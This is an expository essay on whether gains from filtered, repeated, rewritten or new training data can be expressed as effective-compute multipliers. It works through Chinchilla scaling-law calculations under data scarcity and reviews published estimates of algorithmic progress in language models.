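# Measuring gains from better training data in units of compute

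## How AI progress is expressed in compute, and where data enters

Researchers often express progress in artificial intelligence as growth in "effective compute". They estimate how much extra computation the old method would have needed to match an improvement, and count the improvement as that much computation. This lets them compare a bigger computing budget with a better network design on the same scale. Developers also improve the text they train on, by filtering it, repeating it, rewriting it or paying people to produce more, and most published estimates include those gains in the same number. Doing so is easiest to defend while text is plentiful, but training computation has been growing several-fold a year while the supply of human writing hardly grows.

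### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a whole word or a fragment of one. In large samples of English, a token averages about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network predicts each token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely.

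Loss is the average error of these predictions on held-out text, which is text the network did not train on. Lower is better. Formally, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. The usual estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the model. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

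Chinchilla came out of a study of how best to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from parameters and tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite network and shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from one of the original plots and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The originally published constants fitted the same data worse, partly because they were rounded and partly because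 the original team's fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the team later confirmed. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.974, including 0.081 from the finite network and 0.075 from the finite text.

The two penalties are similar in size because Chinchilla, with about 20 tokens per parameter, is close to the best split between network size and data. To stay near that split, a developer who doubles the network must also double the training text, which takes four times the compute. For Chinchilla, this would lower the loss by only 0.034, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

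Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law in what they call the "infinite data regime", where the corpus is larger than the training run, so no text is repeated. Many training runs go over the same text more than once. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write D as the number of unique tokens, U, times the number of epochs, or full passes over the corpus. The Chinchilla formula treats a trillion tokens read once the same as 250 billion tokens read four times.

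### From compute multipliers to effective compute

A compute multiplier is the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a developer who has to spend $10 million on training to reach 40% on a coding test and $100 million to reach 60%. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 halves these costs to $5 million and $50 million. Amodei says every frontier AI company regularly finds multipliers, most of them small (around 1.2), some around 2 and a very few around 10.

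Amodei measures compute in dollars, so a cheaper chip also counts as a multiplier. Most of the research literature measures compute in arithmetic operations, and by that measure a cheaper chip would not count. Amodei also calls such figures a crude average, because models differ in what they are good at.

Effective compute is training compute times the accumulated efficiency multipliers. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a model that uses twice the FLOPs of another and whose method needs half as many FLOPs to reach a given score, so it has four times the effective compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times the compute of those in 2012, and over the same period image classifiers came to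 need 1/25 as much compute to reach a fixed accuracy. Multiplying the two gains gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown called the estimate speculative and warned that separate efficiency gains may not combine so neatly.

Anthropic later used this unit in its safety policy. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, made a fourfold rise in effective compute one of the triggers for a full round of dangerous-capability tests.

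Hernandez and Brown asked how much compute it would have taken to reach the results of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012. Scaling up meant using more compute and more parameters, some tuning, and "the additional data required to avoid overfitting". (A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones.) Their question assumes that this extra data is available. That assumption was harmless in a thought experiment about 2012, but a developer who has already used most of the good text on the web cannot make it.

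### How data came to count as "algorithmic progress"

Hernandez and Brown named algorithmic innovation, data and compute as three drivers of AI progress. Their main result was that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This figure doesn't include gains from better data, because every network learned from the same collection of labelled photographs. The gain could only come from changes to the architecture, optimizer, training schedule and settings.

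Language models, by contrast, are trained on different corpora. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses published models with known size, token count and test score. It modifies the Chinchilla law by multiplying the parameter count N and token count D by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. This gives "effective parameters" and "effective data", which together determine effective compute. If a 2022 model scores better than a 2019 model with the same number of parameters and tokens, this method attributes the whole difference to the publication date. It therefore can't distinguish gains from a better optimizer from gains from a cleaner web crawl. Ho and colleagues do mention pruned datasets and textbook-quality text among the improvements they have in mind.

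"Algorithmic progress" therefore came to mean whatever improvement is left once the analyst has accounted for compute. *AI software progress*, a topic page from Epoch AI, the research group where several of these estimates originated, lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques together and notes that people often call all three algorithmic progress. Some of the people who made the estimates have grown uneasy with the label. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho calls it a bit of a misnomer and thinks that better data may explain most of the gain. Existing estimates put that gain at several-fold a year, but they are very uncertain.

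Ho points out a second problem with how compute is counted. When a large model writes the training text for a small one, analysts normally count only the small model's compute. Omitting the large model's share creates an apparent gain in efficiency.

### What "better data" can mean

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of training data. Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. Quality means data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as experts' worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, or the same web crawl with the junk removed. Coverage means knowledge and skills that the old data lacked. Forethought's example is a step-by-step record of someone building a financial model in a spreadsheet, when the earlier data contained only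 finished spreadsheets.

The scaling law includes data quantity, as D, but it has no term for data quality, which also lacks an accepted measure. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition in which one dataset is better than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar size. Developers therefore have to train models to compare quality, and the result can change with the test. Coverage is the hardest of the three to express in compute. If nothing in the corpus shows how an analyst builds a spreadsheet, a network ten times larger may still not learn to do it, and then no compute multiplier describes what a record of that work adds. Adding the record might also barely change average loss on web text.

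Developers improve their data in four ways. They filter it, removing duplicates and poor pages, which raises quality but reduces quantity. They repeat it for more epochs. They rewrite it, using a language model (a rewriter) to turn, for instance, a rambling web page into a clear explanation. And they make or buy new data, including text that models generate from scratch, demonstrations by paid specialists, and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

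Buying text can improve the quality and coverage of training data, but it is an impractical way to get text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as the large public web archive Common Crawl holds, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Machines produce text far more cheaply. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, though such text may or may not be useful for training.

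### When text runs short

Training is data-constrained when the supply of suitable unique tokens, rather than compute, limits the result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites the gap between the growth of web text, by a factor of about 1.03 a year, and that of pretraining compute, by a factor of about 4, as motivation. The gap is slightly wider in Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), which estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% range of 4 to 6. This pace may not last, since the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year.

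Comparing 1.03 with 4 or 5 overstates the problem somewhat. Under the Chinchilla split, half of the growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale) goes into larger networks, so a fivefold rise in compute calls for about 2.2 times the text, which is still far above 1.03. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets grew at a rate close to this, 2.4 times a year, up to 2024.

How soon this matters depends on the stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and expect it to grow by 0 to 10% a year. They judge that a developer can use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance, and that repeating this text can increase its effective size three- to fivefold. After both adjustments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* gives an effective stock of about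 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate includes an exchange rate between repeated and fresh tokens, so doubts about that rate also apply to the estimate.

The largest training sets with published sizes in 2024 held around 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the central estimate of the stock of text. If training sets grow 2.2 times a year, they would reach that estimate in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues, using a fuller model, give 2028 as the median date for a single training run to use the whole stock, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The date would come about a year sooner if developers train smaller networks on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

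*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This is a share of pages, not tokens, but it means that growth of the web is no longer a good proxy for growth in human writing.

A calculation with the refitted Chinchilla law shows how data scarcity affects gains measured in compute. Suppose that better data lowers the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model to one of the levels below, on the same held-out text. A developer could reach the same loss with the old data by enlarging both the model and the dataset or, if only 1.4 trillion tokens are available, by enlarging the model alone.

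| Loss to match | Compute needed if more text is available | Compute needed if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.940 | 4 times | 4.8 times |
| 1.913 | 16 times | 54 times |
| 1.886 | 100 times | no amount is enough |

In the last row, the penalty for finite text alone keeps the loss above 1.892, however large the network. The exact figures are unreliable. They leave out repeated passes over the data, which would partly make up for the limited text. Xu and colleagues also find that the additive formula fits poorly when data is scarce, because the penalty for limited text grows with the size of the network, so the right-hand column overstates what compute can achieve. Still, the same improvement in data is worth 16 times the compute to a developer with text to spare and 54 times to one without, and for the second developer no amount of compute could match a somewhat larger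 improvement. Can gains from filtered, repeated, rewritten or new data be converted into compute under these conditions, and if so, is one fixed multiplier enough, or does the account need a rate that varies with scale, or a separate axis for data?

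## When better data equals a fixed compute multiplier

Better data is worth a fixed compute multiplier under two conditions. The developer must always be able to get more text, and each token of the better data must replace the same number of old tokens at every scale. Both the result and the ways it can fail follow from the Chinchilla formula.

### The exact conversion

Suppose each token of a better corpus has the same effect as q tokens of the old one. Then D better tokens act like qD old tokens, and the loss becomes:

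L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

A developer with the old corpus gets the same loss by training the same network on qD tokens. The run on better data takes C = 6ND operations, and the matching run takes 6N(qD) = qC. The ratio of compute is q for any N and D.

Developers also choose how to divide compute between network size and amount of text, but this doesn't change the result. Each way of using compute C on the better data gives the same loss as a matching way of using qC on the old data, and vice versa. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same in both cases, so the compute multiplier is exactly q at every scale. If better data acts only by multiplying D, this holds for any formula that gives loss in terms of N and D, including those that don't add the two penalties as the Chinchilla formula does.

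Better data does change the best split of compute between network size and training tokens. Network size should still be proportional to the amount of text, measured in old tokens. If each new token is worth two old ones, a developer with the same compute budget should use a network about 1.4 times as large and train it on about 0.7 times as many tokens, which lowers tokens per parameter from 20 to 10. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who similarly found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with higher-quality data.

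In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) tested whether a token's value stays the same at every scale by deliberately damaging training data. They trained a small eight-layer language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. In each corpus, they corrupted between 0 and 50% of the text samples by replacing half of each sample's tokens with random ones. They then fitted a data term of B/(D^β Q^γ), where D is the corpus size and Q is the share of samples left intact, and got β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. The same exponents described all three corpus sizes, and the damage seemed to affect only the data term.

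Subramanyam and colleagues raise D to the power β and Q to the power γ in their formula, so the value of a token is Q^(γ/β). Here γ/β is about 1.01, and a corpus with half its samples spoiled was worth about as much as a clean corpus of half the size. They take γ < 1 to mean that effective data declines more slowly than quality, but that reading leaves out β. In a parallel test on English-to-German translation, where they blanked out tokens instead of scrambling them, the ratio was 0.69 and a half-spoiled corpus was worth about 62% of a clean one of the same size. So q can be close to constant, at least for random noise and across a hundredfold range of corpus size. They used only one network size per task, so we can't tell from these results whether q also stays constant as networks grow.

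Real improvements in data are less uniform than removing noise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that keeps the web documents most similar to the practice questions of standard tests. Its scaling laws, fitted to more than 500 training runs of 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, give an average multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered text. On one pool of web text, the multiplier was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. So even where a multiplier is a sensible unit, it applies only to a particular corpus and test. The pools in this study held 6.3 trillion and 24 trillion tokens, far more than runs of this size need, so the experiments met the first condition, plentiful text.

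### When unique text runs out

Now suppose that each developer has only U unique tokens and trains on each of them once. The developer with better data trains N parameters on tokens worth qU old ones. The developer with old data can't get qU tokens and can only add parameters. If m is the factor by which the second network must be larger, it solves:

A(mN)^−α + B·U^−β = A·N^−α + B(qU)^−β

Both runs use U tokens, so m is also the compute multiplier. Rearranging gives:

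m = [1 − B·U^−β(1 − q^−β) / (A·N^−α)]^(−1/α)

The fraction is the loss that better data removes, B·U^−β(1 − q^−β), divided by the network penalty, A·N^−α, which is the most that extra parameters can remove. As N grows, the network penalty shrinks and m rises. Once the penalty is no larger than the loss that better data removes, no finite m solves the equation.

This example uses one trillion tokens, q = 2, and Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). The constant E is 1.69 for both developers and cancels out. The data penalty is 0.179 with the old corpus and 0.148 with the better one, a saving of 0.032. A network of 10 billion parameters has a penalty of 0.162, so the old-data developer can match the saving by making the network 1.9 times as large. At 100 billion parameters, the penalty is 0.074 and the multiplier is 5.2. At 500 billion, the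 penalty is 0.043, and matching the saving means removing three-quarters of it, which takes a network 52 times as large. Above about 1.2 trillion parameters, the whole network penalty is smaller than the saving, so no larger network can match it.

These figures depend heavily on the constants, so they illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. The table below repeats the calculation with the unrounded exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, and with the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) report a fit to different experiments, in which they trained networks of 14 million to 600 million parameters on a newer corpus.

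| Constants | m at 10 billion parameters | m at 100 billion | m at 500 billion | No finite m above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.9 | 5.2 | 52 | 1.2 trillion |
| The same, unrounded | 1.7 | 3.9 | 21 | 1.8 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 trillion |
| Qin and colleagues | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 59 trillion |

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues changes the threshold by a factor of almost four, and the 2026 constants change it by a factor of nearly fifty. With every set of constants, the multiplier grows with network size and eventually becomes infinite, but the size at which this happens is very uncertain.

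The multiplier can also be smaller than q. A 10-billion-parameter network trained on a trillion tokens has 100 tokens per parameter, so it is limited mainly by its parameter count. Doubling the value of its data helps little, and a modestly larger network would give the same improvement. With the same trillion tokens, the multiplier equals 2 at about 12 billion parameters under the published constants and about 55 billion under the refitted ones. Both sizes are close to the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, which Besiroglu and colleagues put at around 70 tokens per parameter for the published constants and 20 for their own. Near the best split, using extra compute for parameters helps about as much as using it for tokens, so the capped and uncapped multipliers roughly agree.

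A developer who starts there and can't find more text soon moves away from it. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently at the frontier, and all the growth goes into parameters because the corpus stays at a trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the same data improvement, a doubling of the value of each token, is worth a compute multiplier of 2 at the start, 3.9 after one year and 22 after two. After three years, no amount of compute can match it.

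These estimates extrapolate far beyond the runs used for the refit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which re-examines several published sets of training runs, lists the largest network in those runs at 16.2 billion parameters and the largest corpus at 318 billion tokens. A 500-billion-parameter network is about 30 times larger than any of these. At the refitted threshold of 4.6 trillion parameters, a network would see only 0.2 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their formula fit poorly when there were so few tokens per parameter. They set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which belonged to a group whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute, and they couldn't explain why. If large networks generally do this badly on so little text, the true threshold is lower than the formula implies.

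*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to split compute, but that advice applies to balanced runs, and the capped developer is far from balance. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the network and data penalties interact. On one large set of runs, that formula's error in predicting the loss of larger networks was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. An interaction would change every number in the table, but it wouldn't remove the threshold as long as an infinitely large network still does better with qU tokens than with U.

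The threshold also rises as the corpus grows. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest published training sets in 2024, the threshold is 11 trillion parameters with the published constants and 79 trillion with the refitted ones. Repeating the corpus partly gets around the cap, although the benefit of repeated tokens levels off in the law of Qin and colleagues.

The calculation assumes that the better corpus is as large as the old one, but filtering usually makes it smaller. If a filter discards half the tokens and doubles the average value of a token, a network of a given size reaches the same loss with half the compute. However, the total value of the corpus is unchanged, and so is the lowest loss reachable in one pass over it. The filter therefore gives a factor of two to a developer who is short of compute, but little to one who has compute to spare and is short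 of text.

### Data that changes the exponent β

Even with unlimited text, q may vary with scale. The exponent β controls how quickly the data penalty falls as the corpus grows. If better data has a higher exponent β′, the number of old tokens that one new token replaces is proportional to D^(β′/β − 1), which rises with D.

Even a small change in the exponent can alter the multiplier substantially. Suppose two corpora give equal loss at 1 billion tokens, and the new one has an exponent a tenth higher, 0.402 instead of 0.366. Each new token is then worth two old ones at 1 trillion tokens and four at 1,000 trillion. If the exponent is instead a tenth lower, a new corpus whose tokens are worth twice as much at 1 billion loses that advantage by 1 trillion and is worse beyond that. A developer who measured the multiplier in small experiments would then misjudge it for the final training run. Such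 a change is also hard to detect, because the standard error on β in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is 0.02, more than half of the change in this example.

There is little evidence on whether data changes β. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a filtered web crawl and on computer code. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on the web crawl and 0.53 on code, compared with 0.49 on their main corpus. They concluded that their results don't depend on the dataset, as long as training makes no more than one pass over the data. However, this power equals β/(α + β), so it only constrains the ratio of α to β. A corpus that raised both by the same factor would make loss fall faster without changing the power.

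Records of released models can't show whether better data acts as a fixed compute multiplier either. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their preferred version, in which progress multiplies N and D. Epoch AI later suggested that better data could change the slope of the scaling curve, in which case the data's value in compute would grow with the size of the training run.

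### Data that changes the constant E

E is the loss of a perfect predictor on a given held-out text, so it shouldn't depend on the training data. In practice, the fitted E also reflects any mismatch between the training corpus and the test text. If a network is trained only on recipes, its loss on legal contracts will level off well above that of a perfect predictor. Adding contracts to the corpus lowers that level. This effect corresponds to what Forethought calls coverage, and at least one scaling law fitted to synthetic data allows E to vary.

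Values of E are comparable only when measured on the same held-out text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality, so a corpus of simple sentences would appear to have a very low E if the test text came from the same corpus.

Data that lowers E isn't equivalent to a fixed compute multiplier, even when text is unlimited. On the refitted constants, the reducible part of the loss (the two penalties together) is 0.157 at Chinchilla's scale and falls in proportion to C^−0.178 under the best split. Suppose new data lowers E by 0.02 and changes nothing else. Matching it with the old data takes 1.4 times the compute for a run with a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute, 2.2 times at Chinchilla's scale, about 7 times for a run 100 times larger than Chinchilla, and more than 400 times for a run 10,000 times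 larger. At roughly 100,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss falls to 0.02, and no amount of extra compute on the old data can match the improvement.

A change in E can therefore look like an ordinary multiplier in small experiments. A developer who tests the new data only on small networks would see a multiplier of 1.4 and might reasonably decide not to use the data.

### Counting data gains in their own unit

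*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) is one earlier attempt to separate data from compute. It studies image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In its model, accuracy is the product of two terms, one that rises with effective compute and one that rises with effective data. Each also improves with the year of publication. Progress is compute-augmenting if it lets developers do more with the same compute, and data-augmenting if it lets them do more with the same number of images.

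Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithms expanded effective compute by about 101% a year and effective data by about 38%. These are continuously compounded rates, equivalent to doubling about every 9 months and every 22 months. The range for data runs from −47% to 134%, so the estimate is compatible with no data-augmenting progress. They also divided the total improvement among its causes by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Compute-augmenting progress explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as data-augmenting progress did.

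This result is only weak evidence that compute is the natural unit for measuring better data. The model measures data by the number of images, so the gain from a cleaner collection of the same size would show up as algorithmic progress of one kind or the other. The estimates were also fragile, because Erdil and Besiroglu had too few records to pin down the effect of data and had to impose prior assumptions. Effective compute grew about 20 times more than effective data over the period they covered, so the result doesn't show what developers would do if data became the main constraint.

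Their study does contain an early example of a multiplier that grows sharply as the accuracy target rises. They estimated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. The rate of progress in compute units therefore varied more than tenfold with the choice of target. They explain that early models might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to match the best recent ones.

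For language models, Ho and colleagues add the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data to get a single growth rate for effective compute. By the derivation above, this sum is exact while text is plentiful. Once text is scarce, the sum converts gains in effective data into compute at a rate that no longer applies.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures the gain from earlier training in units of data rather than compute. It compares networks trained only on Python code with networks trained first on ordinary text and then on Python. "Effective data transferred" is the additional Python that a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the earlier training. For a network with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times that amount.

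When Python was scarce, the results followed a simple law:

D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the Python available, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. D_T divided by D_F is approximately the data multiplier. It falls by a factor of 6.6 with a tenfold increase in D_F and rises by a factor of 2.4 with a tenfold increase in N. How much Python the text is worth therefore varies with scale, but in a regular way that a few experiments can establish.

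This unit still works when no finite compute multiplier exists. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of Python, networks trained on Python alone eventually stopped improving as they grew, so no increase in size would let them match networks first trained on other text. The benefit of that earlier training would be infinite in units of compute, but it was finite and measurable in units of Python. This is also direct evidence for the limit in the capped-data example, because it comes from networks trained until they stopped improving rather than from an extrapolated formula.

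Effective data was hard to measure reliably when Python was plentiful, because the loss curves for different amounts of Python lay almost on top of each other and a tiny difference in loss corresponded to a large difference in effective data. The compute multiplier is similarly unreliable when data is scarce. Small networks with plenty of Python even did worse if they were first trained on other text, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. Their main comparison also leaves out the compute spent on that earlier training, much as analysts today often leave out the compute used to rewrite training data.

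A data multiplier can't represent a change in E either. At Chinchilla's scale the data penalty is 0.075, so if new data lowers E by more than this, a network of the same size couldn't match the resulting loss even with an unlimited supply of the old text. One alternative is to predict the loss itself instead of calculating equivalents. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) does this with a law that gives test loss from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of data in the second stage.

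## Estimates from records of released models

Most published estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient come from records of released models. They use each model's training compute, performance on some test and release date. Growth in compute explains part of the improvement over time, and analysts count the rest as progress in "software", meaning both algorithms and data. Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

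The simplest method fixes a level of performance and tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it. This usually leaves only a handful of models per level, and the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Anson Ho points out in a 2026 review for Epoch AI that annualizing that difference gives a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. The alternative is to fit one formula relating performance, compute and date to all the models at once. This makes better use of the records, but the estimate depends on the formula being right.

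### The first estimate for language models

Ho and colleagues took the second route in 2024, with about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss on three standard test sets, two made from Wikipedia articles and one from news text. Their preferred formula is a Chinchilla law without the constant E, which they could not estimate well:

L = A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + B/(D·e^(g_D·t))^β

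Here t is time in years, g_N and g_D are the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, and their sum is the growth rate of effective compute. A and B differ between test sets. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

At this rate, the total gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues caution that no models in their records directly show a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

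The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total. The fitted constants imply that effective parameters grew by about 6% a year and effective data by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so data efficiency would account for more than nine-tenths of the gain. But neither trend is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled versions of their records, a high value for one trend tended to come with a low value for the other. Better use of parameters and better use of text both appear in the records as lower loss in later models, so different splits between them can fit the records almost equally well.

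Seemingly minor choices greatly change how the gain is split between data and parameters. In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues set D to the size of the corpus. When they instead counted all the tokens used in training, including repeats, and dropped models with an unknown number of epochs, the constants implied that effective data grew more than 20-fold a year while effective parameters shrank by 40% a year. Anson Ho also reports that small adjustments to the fitting procedure sometimes assigned most of the gain to parameters.

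*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 study for the view that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", which would suggest that data won't become a bottleneck. The estimated split is too unstable to support that. Even a precise value of g_D would combine gains from better data with gains from methods that learn more from the same text.

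### Later estimates

Later work has largely replaced loss with test scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to convert capability into compute, assuming that models within a generation share their data and training recipe and so differ in score only because of compute. On average, this conversion gives a sixfold gain per year. The estimate is fivefold using the original Llama, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, with four models in each generation.

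Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracked the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach each of a dozen levels on an average of ten benchmarks. The annual gains ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across levels, with a median of 16-fold and a subjectively weighted average of 57-fold. Scher measured how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. This should be easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train new models on the outputs of older ones.

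Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression includes a term for each developer as well as for the date. The gain shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold per year. In their regression on the 122 models from major developers, the estimated gain over the same period was only 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

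| Source | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Range or variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and news text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | Overall guess 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 3.5 | 1.6 for major developers only |
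| Anson Ho's review | Judgement from the published evidence | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% range) |

Anson Ho's guess of 10 includes post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a pretrained network into a usable assistant or reasoning model. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next. Still, different methods all give a severalfold gain each year, and Ho doubts this is a coincidence.

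Policy documents quote different parts of this range. *The Closing Window* (2026), on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times. The safety report lists algorithms and data as separate drivers of progress, but it defines efficiency as needing less compute for the same performance. Estimates based on that definition already include gains from better data, so adding a separate allowance for data quality would count those gains twice.

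### Why the records can't isolate data

Records of released models may include the number of training tokens, but they don't include a measure of the quality of the text. Ho and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained a network with 1.3 billion parameters on different corpora of the same size. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources cut its perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by 0.39.) Ho and colleagues estimate that a typical year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, which makes the change of corpus worth almost four years of progress. An analyst with only parameter and token counts would have credited the whole gain to algorithms. However, much of the gain must come from the match between Wikipedia text and a Wikipedia test, and Ho and colleagues think the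 problem affects only a few of their models.

A further problem is that the 2024 formula assumes every developer has equally good software at any given date. Mertens and colleagues drop that assumption and find that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers do. The factor is about 60 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Microsoft's models of those years included the Phi series, which it trained heavily on synthetic, textbook-style text, so data may explain much of its lead. The regression can't confirm this, because its developer term combines datasets with fine-tuning methods and engineering skill. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute and date. Compute, date and developer together leave almost half of the variation in scores unexplained.

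Unmeasured differences in data quality can also bias the estimated trend. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best text also train on the most of it, a regression that includes only the amount of text will attribute the benefit of quality to quantity, overestimating the effect of scaling and underestimating progress. If developers with better text use less of it, the bias is reversed. Strict filtering might have this second effect, since it improves the text that remains but leaves less of it.

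Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression returned 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody knows. Ho and colleagues may have overestimated progress, because they estimated β, the exponent on data, at 0.04 from their records, whereas controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. The growth rate of effective data is the yearly trend divided by β, so if β is really 0.37, their growth rate is about nine times too high, and effective data grew by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the range of model sizes in their records.

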